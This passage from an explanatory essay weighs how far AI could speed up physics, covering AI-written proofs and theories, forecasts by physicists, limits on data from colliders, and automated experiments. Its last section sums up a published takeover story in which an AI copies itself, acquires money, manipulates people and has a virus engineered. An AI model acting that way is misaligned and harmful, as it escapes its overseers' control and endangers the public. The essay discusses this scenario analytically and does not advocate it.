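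Independent checking has only begun. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

### More theories and the same data

In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity, which he developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra and computing power from OpenAI. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory covers space without matter and is meant to give finite answers where calculations normally give infinite ones. It also reproduces the formula for a black hole's entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has pointed to problems that he attributes to the AI.

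Even if the calculations are correct, neither result would favour Chandrasekaran's theory over string theory, which already reproduces Einstein's equations and, for some black holes, the entropy formula. The new theory would join other candidates that physicists lack the data to rule out.

That list may soon grow quickly. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that submissions of high-energy theory papers have risen about 30 per cent in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8 per cent. At that rate, submissions would double in less than three years. The article adds that AI can generate consistent theories that nobody can test, and that it has not yet led a major discovery in physics.

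The closest thing to an AI-discovered law with experimental support may be a modest result from Emory University. In 2025 Wentao Yu and colleagues filmed charged dust particles floating in a plasma and trained a neural network on their three-dimensional paths. The network learned that two particles exert unequal forces on each other, and its results contradicted common assumptions about how the particles' charges behave. The team checked the learned forces by using them to calculate each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the answers agreed. The network got more out of the data, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it still needed a great many measurements, and the researchers had built symmetries and other physical knowledge into it.

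### What physicists expect

The most quoted forecast comes from Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Wolchover, 2026), he gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years, writing papers as good as Witten's or Arkani-Hamed's with little help. He added that planning a collider ten years ahead was rather pointless, since AI would build it.

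Kaplan has a financial interest in AI, but the technical half of his forecast seems less extravagant now than when he made it months ago. Witten credits Claude in recent papers. Andreas Karch, a theorist in Texas who had written one of the wrong answers in Raju's test, told Kagan-Kans that he keeps AI agents running around the clock and sends them his old papers to look for errors. Other physicists are less impressed. Cari Cesarotti, a researcher at CERN, told Wolchover that students rely too much on chatbots and that AI "is making people worse at physics".

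Kaplan's forecast is about papers, but physics has not lacked papers of Witten's quality. Physicists have had Witten's own for about fifty years and still do not know whether strings exist. In 2012, when the Large Hadron Collider had found the Higgs particle and nothing else, the theorist Mikhail Shifman asked Wolchover how physicists could guess something about nature without guidance from experiments.

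In *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, the physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons grants Kaplan's technical claim but disputes his conclusion. He argues that universities don't hire theorists to produce as many good papers as possible, so excellent AI papers would not automatically lead them to stop employing theorists. Some subfields would forbid AI-written work, and others would adopt it quickly. This seems right about jobs, but it matters less for research into the laws of nature, which an AI company could do without employing any professors.

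These opinions come from interviews and blog posts and are not a representative sample. Physicists who have just had a striking experience with AI are presumably easier to find for an article about it.

### Getting more data without a bigger machine

Shifman's question assumes that the data stay fixed. Besides reasoning about old results, a superintelligence could design better experiments, search the records of past ones and run its own laboratories.

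Computers have already designed instruments that people had not thought of. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors that an algorithm had found by searching through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. For certain signals, the best of these could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human designs can. If the sources of those signals are spread evenly through space, such a detector would record about as many in a week as the human design would in a year. The algorithm needed only the known laws of light and a way to calculate how sensitive each arrangement would be. So far the designs exist only in simulation, and none has been built.

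Archived data can also lead to discoveries. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues went through recordings that an Australian radio telescope had made in 2001 and found a flash, lasting less than five thousandths of a second, that seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. Astronomers have since detected thousands of these fast radio bursts. An AI with access to every telescope's archive might well find other overlooked signals, but it could not find those that no instrument recorded or that were in data physicists threw away.

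Wolchover reports that AI now sorts the debris of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider more accurately than older programs did. Matt Strassler, a theorist she interviewed, thinks the data could still contain undetected light, unfamiliar particles. So far, measurements have matched the Standard Model better as they have become more precise.

Physicists can estimate the limit on what better analysis can add. Because the effects of unknown physics at an energy Λ usually shrink as 1/Λ², the highest detectable Λ grows only as the fourth root of the amount of data. If AI doubled the effective amount of data, the highest detectable Λ would rise by about 19 per cent. A machine with seven times the energy would raise it sevenfold at the same precision. Matching that at the old energy would take 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much data.

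Searches for processes that the Standard Model effectively forbids, such as proton decay, can do better. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) describes an American government programme that chose 278 projects that use AI in science. One of them will help search for another such process, muons turning into electrons.

Automated laboratories can speed up experiments that fit on a bench. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days mixing and heating powders according to recipes that software had chosen. Its builders reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other chemists re-examined the measurements, found errors in the software's analysis of some of them, and argued that none of the compounds was new.

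### How long the large instruments take

Particle physics cannot use most of these shortcuts, because it needs machines that take decades to plan and build. The upgraded Large Hadron Collider, which CERN planned to start in 2030, should run into the early 2040s and collect about ten times as much data as before. By the fourth-root rule, this tenfold increase extends the reach of its precision measurements by a factor of about 1.8.

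CERN's proposed next collider, the Future Circular Collider, would sit in a tunnel 91 kilometres around. According to Wolchover, member countries will not approve or fund it before 2028. CERN hopes to collide electrons there from the late 2040s and protons later in the century, at about seven times the present collider's energy. American physicists want a muon collider instead, which would take roughly 30 years and cost between $10 billion and $20 billion. Neither machine is guaranteed to find anything new.

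A superintelligence with enormous wealth and a large robotic workforce might build the collider in a fraction of the time. A tunnelling machine that advances 15 metres a day would need almost 17 years to dig 91 kilometres, but eight machines working at once could do it in about two. Most of the delay comes from raising money, reaching agreement, and designing and making thousands of magnets. Kaplan's remark that AI will build the collider is therefore a serious answer to Amodei's example, if the AI already has that much power in the physical world.

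Cheaper experiments are another possible source of new data. China plans a lower-energy collider for hundreds of millions of dollars, and other groups are using the decay of thorium-229 to look for changes in the constants of nature. According to Wolchover, nobody knows which of these long shots is worth taking. Better theorists could help to choose, and a superintelligence with enough money could try many of them.

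AI would still face limits on collecting new data. A ring accelerator that reached the energy of strings with present magnets would be so large that a particle would take about 200 years to complete one lap. An AI might invent a much better accelerator, but it would have to improve on present technology by a factor of about 10¹⁴ in energy. It also could not make astronomical events happen sooner. Stars explode in our galaxy perhaps twice a century, and physicists who want to study the neutrinos from a nearby explosion have to wait for one.

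### Dangerous technology without new laws

When the next collider gets built may not matter much to somebody worried about AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on new fundamental physics. In the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI copies itself, acquires money, manipulates people and has a virus engineered, all of which the known laws of physics allow. They also point to living things as evidence of what those laws permit. A single-celled alga is a microscopic factory that runs on sunlight and builds copies of itself, sometimes in less than a day.

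The blog 4 gravitons argues that a theory deeper than the Standard Model would matter only at very high energies, so it would be of practical use only to someone who routinely handles such energies or plans to travel vast distances through space. An AI with more immediate goals would probably not bother with it. This fits Carroll's argument that physicists already know the laws behind everyday matter.

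A reader of the blog objected that a deeper theory could have unexpected uses. He had heard the physicist Michael Peskin suggest that an undiscovered process might turn matter into antimatter efficiently, which would provide an extraordinary fuel. The blogger answered that particles that interact very weakly are expensive to collect, even when they are not expensive to make. Physicists have filled a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice with detectors to catch a few neutrinos. The blogger doubts that any undiscovered particle could be collected on an industrial scale, though he accepts that he could be wrong.

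If known physics is enough, an AI would still need experiments in chemistry and biology. These are much faster and cheaper than experiments in particle physics, and robots can run thousands of them in parallel. The reply that a superintelligence would gather data faster is therefore strongest for the technologies that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, and weakest for quantum gravity. Even in biology, some delays are hard to avoid. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and studying a disease that develops over months takes months, unless somebody finds a way to predict its course from the first few days.
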